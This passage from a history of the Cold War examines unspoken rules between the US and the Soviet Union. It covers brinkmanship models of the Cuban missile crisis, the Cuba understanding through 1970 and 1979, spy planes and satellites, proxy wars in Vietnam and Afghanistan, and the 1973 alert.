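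Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain why such a threat has to be limited. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, but the rival may refuse to give way, or the disaster may happen by mistake. It is therefore safer to use the smallest threat that will work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Khrushchev values withdrawing the missiles at −4, keeping them without a war at 2, and a war at −100. If refusing to withdraw carries a chance *q* of war, the expected value of refusing is 2(1 − *q*) − 100*q*. He withdraws only if *q* is above about 6 per cent.

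Suppose Kennedy loses 10 if the missiles stay in Cuba and 100 if there is a war, and he thinks there is an even chance that Khrushchev will refuse whatever the danger. Without a threat, Kennedy loses 10. If he makes a threat strong enough to move the more cautious Khrushchev, his expected loss is half of 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, which is less than 10 only if *q* is below about 11 per cent. The useful range is therefore between 6 and 11 per cent. If Kennedy thinks the chance of a stubborn Khrushchev is four in five, the upper limit falls below 3 per cent, which is less than the 6 per cent minimum, so no threat is worth making.

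In the same example, if the promise to remove the Jupiters lowers Khrushchev's loss on withdrawal from 4 to 1, he gives way at a risk of about 3 per cent, half what it took before. A concession can therefore make a threat work at a lower risk of war, so the bargain does not refute Schelling. Robert Kennedy used both in one conversation with Dobrynin. He offered to remove the Jupiters, and he said that some generals were "itching for a fight" and that events might get out of control. Kennedy was probably applying pressure, but Dobrynin also thought he had never seen him so upset.

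Dixit and his colleagues conclude from their model that the crisis came very close to the brink. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have estimated *q* with any confidence, let alone kept it between two limits. Kennedy could decide where to stop ships, but he didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, and Khrushchev hadn't authorised the attack on the U-2.

Katzenstein makes a similar argument about uncertainty. He notes that Schelling recognised that some of the danger must be outside the threatening side's control. But Schelling also believed that decisions, not accidents, cause nuclear war. Katzenstein reports that Schelling was exuberant during the crisis because he expected Khrushchev to suffer a humiliating defeat, and that he could not understand the anxiety in the White House. Katzenstein adds that the United States had about seventeen times as many nuclear weapons as the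 Soviet Union, which should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to bomb them. In his view, both leaders came to fear an accidental war more than they feared each other.

Luck can't be the whole explanation either, because people also made good decisions. Kennedy chose not to strike back after the U-2 was lost, and if Ketov is right, Arkhipov recognised a signal that his captain had missed. Even a torpedo launch might not have led to general nuclear war, since the leaders could still have tried to stop the escalation. But Arkhipov could have been on any of the four submarines, and no policy in Washington or Moscow had put him on that conning tower. Schelling's theory better explains why each leader gave ground than why nobody started a war before then.

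### A direct line and a test ban

During the crisis, formal messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and Robert Kennedy ended his meeting with Dobrynin by giving him a direct telephone number for the White House. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so that each side would have a written text to translate.

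A faster line could shorten delays but could not make people honest or careful. Dobrynin's false assurances about the missiles had reached Robert Kennedy without technical difficulty. Notes to *Meeting on the Soviet Union*, a transcript from President Kennedy's White House recordings, describe another problem from September 1962, when Khrushchev appeared to believe that Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin Washington would accept a long moratorium on nuclear tests. Back channels let the two sides explore concessions they could not discuss openly, but left few people able to correct a mistake.

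In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty. Negotiations over a ban had begun in 1958, before the crisis, but the crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to settle. The three countries avoided a dispute over inspections on Soviet territory by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

### The Cuba understanding

Unlike the hotline and the test ban, the bargain over Cuba never became a signed agreement. Kennedy had promised not to invade on the condition of UN inspection, but Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to allow inspectors in. American and Soviet negotiators tried to write a formal settlement and failed.

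In December 1962 Khrushchev asked Kennedy to register the pledges with the United Nations. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had already removed its missiles and bombers, while nobody could check an American promise that had to last for years. Kennedy replied that he still needed assurances that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would not attack its neighbours.

The bargain was therefore something between a treaty and an unspoken rule. The leaders had put much of it into letters, but each had attached conditions that the other had not fully met. A draft memorandum for Nixon in 1970 called it an "implicit" understanding that was "never formally buttoned down". The State Department's *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan* reproduces the draft, along with a handwritten note that the draft was not going to the president. By 1970 both sides had kept the essential terms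 for almost eight years. The Soviet missiles had not come back, and the United States had not invaded.

### A submarine base at Cienfuegos

On 4 August 1970 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Moscow still observed the understanding and expected Washington to do the same. Three days later Kissinger confirmed that the United States would not use force to change Cuba's government. He understood the Soviet Union to have agreed in return to keep no offensive or nuclear weapons "on Cuban soil". The US Coast Guard had just sent a cutter to escort a Soviet tanker because of a report that Cuban exiles meant to sink it.

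The letters of 1962 did not mention submarines. In *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba* (1970), Kissinger told Nixon on 18 September that photographs showed a probable submarine base in the bay of Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. A week later he told Dobrynin that American officials had left the base's purpose vague in public so that the Soviets could withdraw without a confrontation. He said Washington would treat the matter as a training exercise if the ships left.

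Moscow replied on 6 October that it was doing nothing in Cuba that contradicted the understanding. On 9 October, Kissinger gave Dobrynin an unsigned note that defined what would count as a forbidden base. The Soviets were not to store nuclear weapons in Cuba or transfer them to or from ships in its ports. They also could not build repair yards for submarines and missile-armed ships, station repair ships there for long periods, or build communications facilities for submarines. The submarine tender, a ship that services submarines, left on 10 October.

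The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 13 October records Kissinger telling officials that Nixon wanted no suggestion "that we forced them to back down". Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson thought it "a major gain" that Moscow now accepted that the 1962 agreement covered missile submarines.

The episode suggests that a real rule was at work, because Moscow gave up a useful base, each side tied its restraint to the other's, and the side accused of a breach denied it and withdrew. The rule still had to be reinforced. Another *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger's protest, when the tender headed back to Cuba in 1971, that its presence alone made Cienfuegos a base. *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), an Ohio State University thesis, reports that negotiations ending that May restricted the use of tenders in the region.

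Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin also help to show whether the 1962 crisis revealed a rule or created one. On 25 September, Dobrynin asked whether the Americans thought the Soviets had violated the understanding. Kissinger told Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that he had said yes but had called the question legalistic. He had also told Dobrynin that in 1962 the United States had acted drastically "even though there was no understanding".

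The ban on Soviet offensive weapons in Cuba was new in 1962, at least as a limit both sides accepted. The American assurance against invading Cuba was also new. Washington had strong reason to avoid giving it after backing a failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. Neither power accepted a general ban on nuclear weapons near the other's territory, and American missile submarines continued to operate within range of the Soviet Union.

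The reluctance to fight each other openly predated the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both shown it in Berlin in 1961, and they relied on it in October 1962, when Kennedy chose a quarantine and Khrushchev turned his ships around. The crisis probably strengthened this rule, because both men had seen how little control they might have once the shooting started.

### A brigade in 1979

The 1979 test began with American intelligence, not with a change in Cuba. On 30 August Senator Frank Church announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade on the island. Carter called the situation unacceptable. Moscow answered in early September that the unit was a training centre that had been there for seventeen years. *Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff* describes the reply as mild enough to suggest that the Soviets were looking for a way out.

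In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* (1979), Stansfield Turner could not say whether the unit the Americans had found dated from 1962 or the mid-1970s. If it dated from 1962, he thought its purpose had probably been to commit Moscow to defending Cuba against an American invasion.

The 1962 letters gave Washington a weak case for demanding a withdrawal. Khrushchev's private letter had suggested that Soviet specialists might leave, but Kennedy's reply, which Khrushchev accepted, asked only for the removal of offensive weapons. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reported that the Soviets had broken no treaty or law. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* reports that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Dobrynin five times and the Soviet foreign minister twice to seek a withdrawal, but Moscow refused.

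Brezhnev replied to Carter over the hotline on 27 September, in a message that appears in the CPSU Politburo's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979). He denied that there was a combat unit and advised Carter to "drop this version", but he also promised not to change the centre's purpose.

Carter largely accepted this. In his 1 October address, *Soviet Troops in Cuba* (1979), he maintained that the unit was a combat brigade of two or three thousand men with about forty tanks, but said it posed no direct threat to the United States. He also reported that both governments had reaffirmed the understandings of 1962 and 1970. The Wilson Center describes the brigade as a residual presence from the aftermath of the missile crisis. If so, Washington had mistaken a long-standing arrangement for a new challenge, partly because no signed text specified which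 Soviet troops could stay.

The dispute delayed the Senate's consideration of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

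## Spying from the air and from orbit

In 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their country, and Khrushchev abandoned a summit because of it. Another U-2 found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. By 1972 Moscow had come to tolerate spy satellites, though it never accepted spy planes over its territory. That year the two governments signed a treaty in which each promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance, which everybody understood to include satellites.

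### Open Skies and the U-2

Eisenhower first sought Soviet consent to aerial photography. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them, an idea that became known as Open Skies. Soviet leaders rejected it as a cover for espionage. Secrecy was also one of their military assets. Anyone could learn a good deal about American bases from maps and newspapers, but Moscow barred foreigners from much of the Soviet Union, so Washington would have learned far more from the exchange than Moscow would have.

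The Defense Department's *Maybe You Had to Be There* explains that Washington wanted pictures of the Soviet Union largely because it feared a sudden nuclear attack. In July 1956 the CIA began taking them without Soviet permission. The agency's director said in his *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that experts had been confident they could design a plane that could fly over the country "unintercepted". Soviet radar tracked the U-2s, but for almost four years Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach them. Moscow complained but gave the flights little publicity, probably because it would have had to admit it couldn't stop them. As with the air war over Korea, both governments knew much more than they told the public.

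On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived. Washington first claimed that the plane had strayed over the border. When Moscow disproved this, the American government admitted that it was spying, and Eisenhower took responsibility.

The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960) records what Khrushchev told French president Charles de Gaulle on 15 May, just before a four-power summit in Paris. Khrushchev accepted that every country gathered intelligence but said "there are limits to what is permissible". His example of a legal method was an ambassador who reports what he comes across. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added that only a war could justify using military aircraft. Khrushchev also complained that the Americans had threatened nuclear war if Soviet planes ever appeared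 over the United States, and asked why only they should have that right.

He seems to have objected to the admission at least as much as to the flight. In his statement, he asked how anyone could negotiate with a government that had declared such intrusions to be its policy. If Eisenhower had denied the flights, however implausibly, he would have conceded that they were wrong. Instead, he had come close to claiming a right to them. But some of the outrage may have been tactical. According to *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974), a memoir by Vernon Walters of the American delegation, de Gaulle pointed out that Khrushchev had known about the U-2 when he agreed to come.

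Walters recalled Eisenhower telling the meeting that American aircraft would not fly over the Soviet Union again. But Eisenhower refused to apologise, and Khrushchev broke off the summit and withdrew an invitation to Moscow, according to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960). Eisenhower had also brought a plan, quoted by the blog iRevolutions, for the United Nations to carry out aerial surveillance only over countries that agreed to it.

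### Flights along the border

The U-2 was the best-known part of a much larger effort. American aircraft also flew along Soviet borders to record radar and radio signals. These planes were slower and flew much lower than a U-2, and Soviet fighters attacked them repeatedly. The National Security Agency's *Dedication and Sacrifice* dates the first documented attack to October 1949 and counts thirty Soviet attacks over the following decades, thirteen of them successful. It also counts more than forty reconnaissance aircraft shot down in Europe and the Pacific between 1945 and 1977, a figure that is not limited to Soviet attacks.

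Counts of the men lost are less consistent. Air & Space Magazine's *Secret Casualties of the Cold War* says that more than 200 airmen were shot down while spying on the Soviet Union. The Defense POW/Missing Personnel Office's *Cold War Fact Sheet* (2012) lists 126 Americans still unaccounted for from 14 missions, but that total includes 29 men from a plane North Korea shot down in 1969 and 16 who vanished in a typhoon. According to the Cold War Museum, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviets shot down nine American aircraft over their territory in the 1950s. His figure leaves out planes that fell into the sea outside the border.

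In September 1958, Soviet fighters shot down an American C-130 transport plane over Armenia, killing all seventeen men on board. The crew had orders to stay over Turkey, a hundred miles from the border, but may have followed a stronger radio beacon on the Soviet side. Moscow claimed that the plane had fallen on its territory. This time the United States had a reason to expose the Soviet secret, because Eisenhower hoped to learn what had happened to eleven missing crewmen. He released a recording of the Soviet pilots talking as they attacked, but Washington still did not tell the families what the plane had been doing.

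The shooting became rarer in the 1960s. In *A Dangerous Business*, a history of the US Navy's part in these flights, Schindler writes that Soviet fighters still came dangerously close to Navy reconnaissance planes but did not shoot down another one. He thinks Moscow was unwilling to risk a wider confrontation. The Navy's newer planes were also faster, which may have helped. Soviet forces shot down an American RB-47 over the Barents Sea on 1 July 1960, after Khrushchev's protest in Paris, so the protest was not the turning point.

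By the middle of the decade, the two sides had come close to a workable limit. American planes could listen from outside Soviet airspace, and Soviet pilots could harass them but not fire. Such a limit still depends on pilots flying safely at close quarters, as the 2001 collision between an American plane and a Chinese fighter off Hainan showed.

### Why satellites were different

At the Paris summit, de Gaulle complained that a Soviet satellite was passing over France many times a day. Accounts of Khrushchev's answer differ. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 445th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that in late May 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter reported that Khrushchev did not care how many satellites flew over his territory. Eisenhower added that Khrushchev had said anyone could take all the pictures he wished from them. Walters, writing fourteen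 years later, remembered Khrushchev raising his hands to heaven and swearing that his satellite carried no cameras. He may have said both, but the council's record is closer to the event. It also shows that American officials decided to quote his remark if anyone called their satellites provocative.

Khrushchev gave up little by making the remark. The United States had not yet recovered any reconnaissance photographs from orbit, and the Soviet Union could not have shot down a satellite. He also had less to protest about with a satellite than with a U-2, since there would be no captured pilot to display.

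The Soviet Union had itself set the precedent for crossing other countries from orbit without permission when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Those countries' governments did not object. In a United Nations committee debate in 1961, one speaker concluded from this silence that governments had tacitly accepted that their sovereignty stopped at air space. The old legal theory that a country's rights extended upward without limit was now a problem for Soviet lawyers, because it implied that Sputnik had violated the sovereignty of every country it crossed. A paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the American spy-satellite agency, describes how Soviet writers looked for a theory that would allow Sputnik but make spying from space illegal.

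That distinction was hard to apply. Governments can tell where a satellite is going, but usually can't inspect what it carries. A satellite also can't turn aside at a border, so any country that wanted to put something useful into orbit had to send it over other countries. This made satellites different in kind from aircraft, and Schelling thought a tacit limit required such a difference. No treaty defined where airspace ended and space began, but governments could tell a U-2 from a satellite without an exact boundary.

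### CORONA

Eisenhower approved a secret satellite called CORONA in February 1958. It took photographs on film and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule that an aircraft could catch in mid-air. NRO's *CORONA* recounts that twelve missions failed and a thirteenth succeeded but carried no film.

The first fully successful Corona mission began on 18 August 1960, less than four months after Powers was shot down. The satellite photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory on 3,000 feet of film. CIA's *About CORONA* says that this one mission brought back more photographic coverage of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 flights combined. The NRO says that it also produced more film than the whole U-2 programme had, but film length is a poor measure because the cameras differed.

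CORONA's first camera covered wide areas but could show only objects about forty feet across or larger, and the early pictures were of limited use. Even so, within months the programme had helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. It lasted for 145 missions, and by the end its cameras could show objects five to seven feet across.

### Objections at the United Nations

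The American government worked to make satellite reconnaissance seem normal. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) sets out the policy of 10 July that year. Officials were to maintain that space was as free as the high seas, to say "observation" or "photographic" satellites instead of "reconnaissance" satellites, and to draw no attention to work on anti-satellite weapons. They were also to spread the idea that interfering with another country's spacecraft in peacetime was illegal. Washington had already admitted to the U-2 flights, and it would tell selected allies about the satellite programme only orally, so that Moscow would not get usable evidence of another official admission.

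Two months later the Soviet Union tried to outlaw the practice. It presented a draft declaration on space law at the United Nations on 10 September 1962, according to UN records. *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965) reproduces a clause that called the use of satellites to gather intelligence "incompatible with the objectives of mankind". In the spring of 1963 Moscow added that countries should not have to return a spacecraft if they found spying devices on board.

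Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, published that October, describes the legal disagreement. The Americans compared a satellite to a ship watching a coast from the high seas. The Soviets answered that espionage was an international wrong wherever it was conducted from. The American position had the clear advantage of applying to both sides. Donald Quarles, a former deputy secretary of defense, had said that Washington would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites.

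As late as 17 August 1963, The Press' *Space Co-operation Details Awaited* (1963) reported that spying from space was still the main point in dispute. But on 13 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of principles, without the Soviet clause.

Moscow had probably lost interest in a ban because its own spy satellites had begun flying in 1962. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) describes a July 1963 memo in which the CIA's director told Rusk that the agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite pictures. Relations were also improving. In *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker (1963) advised Rusk that the test ban talks and Moscow's break with China made an agreement on space law more likely, though they saw this only as an opening worth exploring.

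Soviet objections continued after 1963. Colonel F. Ned Hand, who represented the Defense Department in the UN talks, reported in October 1965 that the Soviet bloc had dropped the clause but was still making the argument behind it. Moscow now wanted countries to be required to return spacecraft and their crews only if the launch had complied with the 1963 declaration, which it interpreted as excluding spying. A Soviet delegate asked whether his country would have to return a bomb on a "silver platter". Hand feared that accepting this wording would reopen the question of whether spy satellites were legal, and that a UN majority might then vote to ban them. No ban followed, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, did not prohibit spy satellites.

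Moscow had therefore let the satellites pass without giving up its legal objection, much as Washington had acquiesced in Soviet control of Eastern Europe without consenting to it.

### National technical means

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty gave this practice some legal protection. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the day after the last CORONA launch. It limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared such defences because a rival that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

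Under Article XII, each country would use "national technical means of verification", the treaty's term for satellites and other remote sensors, to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment. An accompanying agreement on offensive missiles contained the same promises. These clauses let the two governments avoid the dispute over inspectors on Soviet soil that had kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

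The treaty protected only technical means used in accordance with international law, so a U-2 over Soviet territory would not have qualified. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a country that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The treaty did not mention satellites, and the American government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978, six years after signing a treaty that depended on the practice.

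### What visibility made possible

Gaddis gave satellites almost as much credit for the long peace as he gave nuclear weapons, according to the E-International Relations essay. He argued that they let each superpower judge the other's capabilities to a degree "totally unprecedented" among great powers. Neither had to assume the worst about the other's missile force, and a large attack was hard to prepare unseen. The Lowy Institute adds that satellites can deter an attack because the potential attacker knows its rival is watching.

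Visibility also let each side check whether the other was keeping to agreed limits. In Myerson's two-stage game, a player who cheats loses later only because the other player notices and changes its behavior. Satellites could detect cheating with missile silos and radars, which are large and stay in one place. The best example came in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites exposed the breach before the radar was working, although they had not prevented it.

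It is harder to show that they prevented a war. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) notes that researchers have struggled to find a systematic link between new technology and patterns of war and peace. The paper suggests that technology often changes the deals governments make rather than their actions. The 1972 agreements fit this suggestion, since probably neither government would have accepted limits on its missiles without a way to count the other's.

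Better information could alarm the weaker side. Satellites had removed American fears about Soviet missile strength, and in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile strength for years and could no longer rely on the bluff. This may have been one of his reasons for deciding, the following spring, to send missiles to Cuba.

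Satellites also missed a great deal. CORONA's film had to return to Earth before anyone could see it, and by the end of the programme a mission lasted up to nineteen days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. Such a satellite could reveal a missile base that took months to build, but it was little help in predicting what an army would do the next day. Photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried or why troops were in a particular place. In 1979 American intelligence could not say how long the Soviet brigade had been in Cuba.

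Overhead surveillance failed worst with biological weapons. In April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, the two powers signed a convention that banned these weapons but provided no effective way to check compliance. The Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme in laboratories that looked like civilian ones from above. The biological and missile cases also differed in other ways, including how much each side valued the weapons, but Moscow had far less reason to fear discovery in a laboratory than at a missile site.

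### Weapons against satellites

Leaving the other side's satellites alone became restraint only once both sides had weapons that could destroy them. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed an American satellite in 1960. In the 1960s the United States deployed Thor missiles with nuclear warheads on a Pacific island to attack satellites, and from 1968 the Soviet Union tested a spacecraft that approached its target and exploded, but neither side attacked the other's satellites.

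Gaddis thought the Thors were mainly a defence against nuclear weapons in orbit. Both sides also had practical reasons not to attack satellites. A nuclear explosion in space could disable American satellites as well as Soviet ones, and either side could expect to lose its own satellites if it attacked the other's. This risk of retaliation made each side's restraint depend on the other's, as one would expect of a rule between rivals.

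As Gaddis recognised, though, the rule applied only in peacetime, and satellites might have mattered most in the last days before a war. A government preparing to attack would have had good reason to disable its rival's satellites first. After losing a satellite, the rival would have had to decide whether it had malfunctioned or an attack was beginning.

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, proposed that both powers scrap their anti-satellite weapons, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. Western experts thought he was worried about the missile defence plan Ronald Reagan had announced that March. The State Department promised to study the offer. Two years later an American F-15 fighter fired a missile that destroyed an ageing American satellite.

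## Proxy wars, the October 1973 alert and encounters at sea

The two powers left each other's satellites alone, but each kept arming people who were fighting the other's clients. In a proxy war, a great power arms or directs others and keeps its own forces out of open combat with its rival. The Soviet Union had stretched that condition in Korea by sending pilots to fight in disguise. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, one superpower fought openly with its own army while the other supplied the enemy, but they never both fought openly in the same war.

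### Vietnam

American combat troops arrived in South Vietnam in 1965, and by 1969 more than half a million Americans were serving there. The Soviet Union sent North Vietnam anti-aircraft missiles, along with Soviet soldiers to operate them until Vietnamese crews learned how. In the spring of 1965 Washington would not let its pilots bomb the first missile sites, partly for fear of killing Soviet technicians. In July a missile shot down an American fighter, and within days Johnson ordered attacks on the sites, although his officials believed Soviet crews were manning them. Neither government drew attention to the Soviet crews in public. As in Korea, the rule survived because both sides avoided acknowledging that they were shooting at each other.

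Soviet ships were harder to overlook, because they sailed under their own flag. Much of North Vietnam's imported fuel and equipment came through the port of Haiphong, often in Soviet vessels. American commanders wanted to mine the port, but Johnson refused throughout his presidency, and Nixon held off until 1972. This restraint hurt the American war effort, since the cargoes helped North Vietnam keep fighting. In June 1967 American pilots strafed a Soviet freighter, the *Turkestan*, and killed a crewman. The US government first denied the attack and later admitted it, perhaps because it knew it had broken an unspoken rule.

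In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with regular troops, and the United States stepped up its bombing of the North. In a chapter of Krepon, Drezin and Newbill's *Declaratory Diplomacy* (1999), the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson writes that American aircraft hit four Soviet merchant ships in April, four days before Kissinger visited Moscow to prepare for a summit. The Soviets protested but did not cancel the visit.

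On 8 May Nixon announced that he was mining Haiphong. He gave foreign ships three daylight periods to leave before the mines became active. Like the quarantine of Cuba, mining left the next decision to the other side. An American warship that tried to stop a Soviet freighter might have had to fire on it, but a mine would harm only a ship whose captain chose to sail into the minefield. Moscow condemned the mining but did not challenge it, and received Nixon two weeks later.

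A rule probably doesn't explain Soviet restraint here. Brezhnev wanted the summit, which was to produce the ABM Treaty and an agreement on offensive missiles, and he had reason to worry about Nixon's new friendship with China. The three days' notice is better evidence of a rule, because it shows that Nixon was willing to close the port but took trouble to avoid sinking a Soviet ship.

### Afghanistan

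In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan to save a communist government. This time the Soviet Union fought openly, with about 100,000 troops, and the United States armed the resistance. The CIA at first bought mostly Soviet-designed weapons from countries such as Egypt and China, so that a captured rifle would not prove American involvement. Pakistan's intelligence service received the weapons and decided which Afghan groups got them, and American officers stayed out of the fighting.

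In 1986 Washington supplied Stingers, portable anti-aircraft missiles that were plainly American. Some officials had opposed this because it would make American involvement impossible to deny and might provoke Moscow. The Soviet Union did not retaliate against the United States, so by then deniability seems to have mattered less than keeping American soldiers out of the war.

The Soviet border was a firmer limit. Mohammad Yousaf, the Pakistani officer who ran the supply operation, wrote in *The Bear Trap* that he had sent Afghan teams across the river border to attack targets inside the Soviet Union. The raids stopped in 1987 after Moscow threatened Pakistan. Soviet and Afghan government aircraft sometimes bombed Pakistani border areas, but the Soviet army did not invade Pakistan to cut off the weapons. Pakistan was therefore a sanctuary for the resistance, though a less secure one than Manchuria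 had been for Soviet fighter planes in the Korean War.

### The dead

The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin, in *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018), estimates that more than fourteen million people died in Asia's Cold War conflicts. By comparison, about 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and about 15,000 Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan. The book covers conflicts from the Chinese civil war to the Iran–Iraq war. Many of them had local causes and would probably have happened anyway, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to the superpowers. But foreign weapons and money made several of the conflicts longer and deadlier. The rule against direct combat, which protected Americans and Soviets from each other, did not protect the people whose countries they fought over.

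### Two airlifts

A proxy war was most dangerous when one side's client was about to be crushed. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a limited success that would force Israel to negotiate. The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history of the Pentagon's part in the crisis, reports that he told Moscow of his plans only three days before the attack, though the Soviets already knew of the preparations. Moscow expected its clients to lose and hoped to prevent a rout.

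On 9 October Israel told Washington that it had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 tanks. The next day American officials learned that Soviet transport planes were flying arms to Syria and Egypt. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported 35 flights, which together could carry about 1,100 tons. The Soviets had also put seven airborne divisions on alert.

Washington first tried to hide its help to Israel. Israeli airliners with no visible markings picked up missiles at a naval air station in Virginia, where a television cameraman filmed one of the planes. Kissinger then wanted to charter American commercial aircraft, but the airlines refused to fly into a war. When the Pentagon sent military transports, it planned to have them land at night and leave before dawn. Crosswinds in the Azores delayed them, and they arrived on Sunday morning to cheering crowds. The airlift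 lasted 33 days and carried 22,395 tons.

Kissinger wanted secrecy mainly so that Arab governments could ignore American support for Israel, a different reason from Truman's in Korea. "We will lose all our Arab friends," he said when a colleague proposed an open airlift. Arab oil producers responded to the airlift by cutting production and refusing to sell to the United States, but the Soviet Union did not treat the flights as a reason to fight. Both powers evidently regarded sending weapons as allowed, even during a battle.

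### A ceasefire with slippage

On 20 October Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, flew to Moscow and negotiated a ceasefire. The UN Security Council endorsed it on 22 October. Israel was then close to surrounding Egypt's Third Army, a force of 20,000 men on the east bank of the Suez Canal.

Kissinger undermined his own agreement. Messages from his plane had reached the Israelis late, so he cabled that Washington "could accept Israel's taking slightly longer" to stop. Visiting Israel on the way home, he told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight while he was flying. The National Security Archive calls this a "virtual green light".

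Kissinger later said that he might have given such an impression by accident and that the Israelis went much further than he expected. But in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2023), William Quandt, who was on the National Security Council staff during the war, cites an Israeli cable that makes this hard to accept. In the cable, Israel's ambassador reports that Kissinger told him on 23 October that Washington would not press Israel to return to the ceasefire lines.

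Brezhnev complained the same day over the hotline. His *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. Nixon's answer was misleading. Quandt suspects that Nixon didn't know what Kissinger was telling the Israelis.

### Brezhnev's letter and DEFCON 3

On 24 October Sadat asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. At 9:35 that evening Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter from Brezhnev. The *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) accused Israel of ignoring the Security Council and proposed that the two powers send soldiers to Egypt together. Brezhnev wrote that if Washington would not act jointly, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

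Kissinger was determined to refuse. Soviet troops in Egypt might have ended up in combat with the Israelis, and the United States would then have had to abandon Israel or join the fighting. Moorer thought the Middle East was the worst place in the world to fight the Soviets, because American forces could not count on help from NATO allies. Kissinger also suspected that Moscow was exploiting Watergate, the scandal that was destroying Nixon's presidency. He told Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, "They find a cripple facing impeachment."

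Nixon was asleep, and Haig did not want to wake him. Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, Moorer and a few others met in the White House at about 10:40 p.m. An hour later Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels and their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis. The group also moved two aircraft carriers closer to the war, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and told the 82nd Airborne Division to prepare for deployment. At 5:40 a.m. they sent Brezhnev a reply in Nixon's name, warning that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences".

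At a press conference on 26 October, Nixon said that he had ordered the alert himself, and in his memoirs he wrote that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm reaction. According to the Pentagon's history, however, he learned of the night's events from Haig the next morning and then approved them.

Kissinger wanted Soviet leaders to notice the alert without the American public learning of it, but that was never likely because so many reservists were getting telephone calls. He learned from the radio that the news was out. Dobrynin's *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1974) notes that radio stations were reporting the alert before the White House called Dobrynin, though the stations could give no reason for it.

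### Two retreats

The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling body, met after the alert. Its members were indignant and called Nixon's decision irresponsible, a former Soviet diplomat recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Some wanted to mobilise Soviet forces, according to the OSD Historical Office, but Brezhnev preferred to ignore the alert. "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first," he said.

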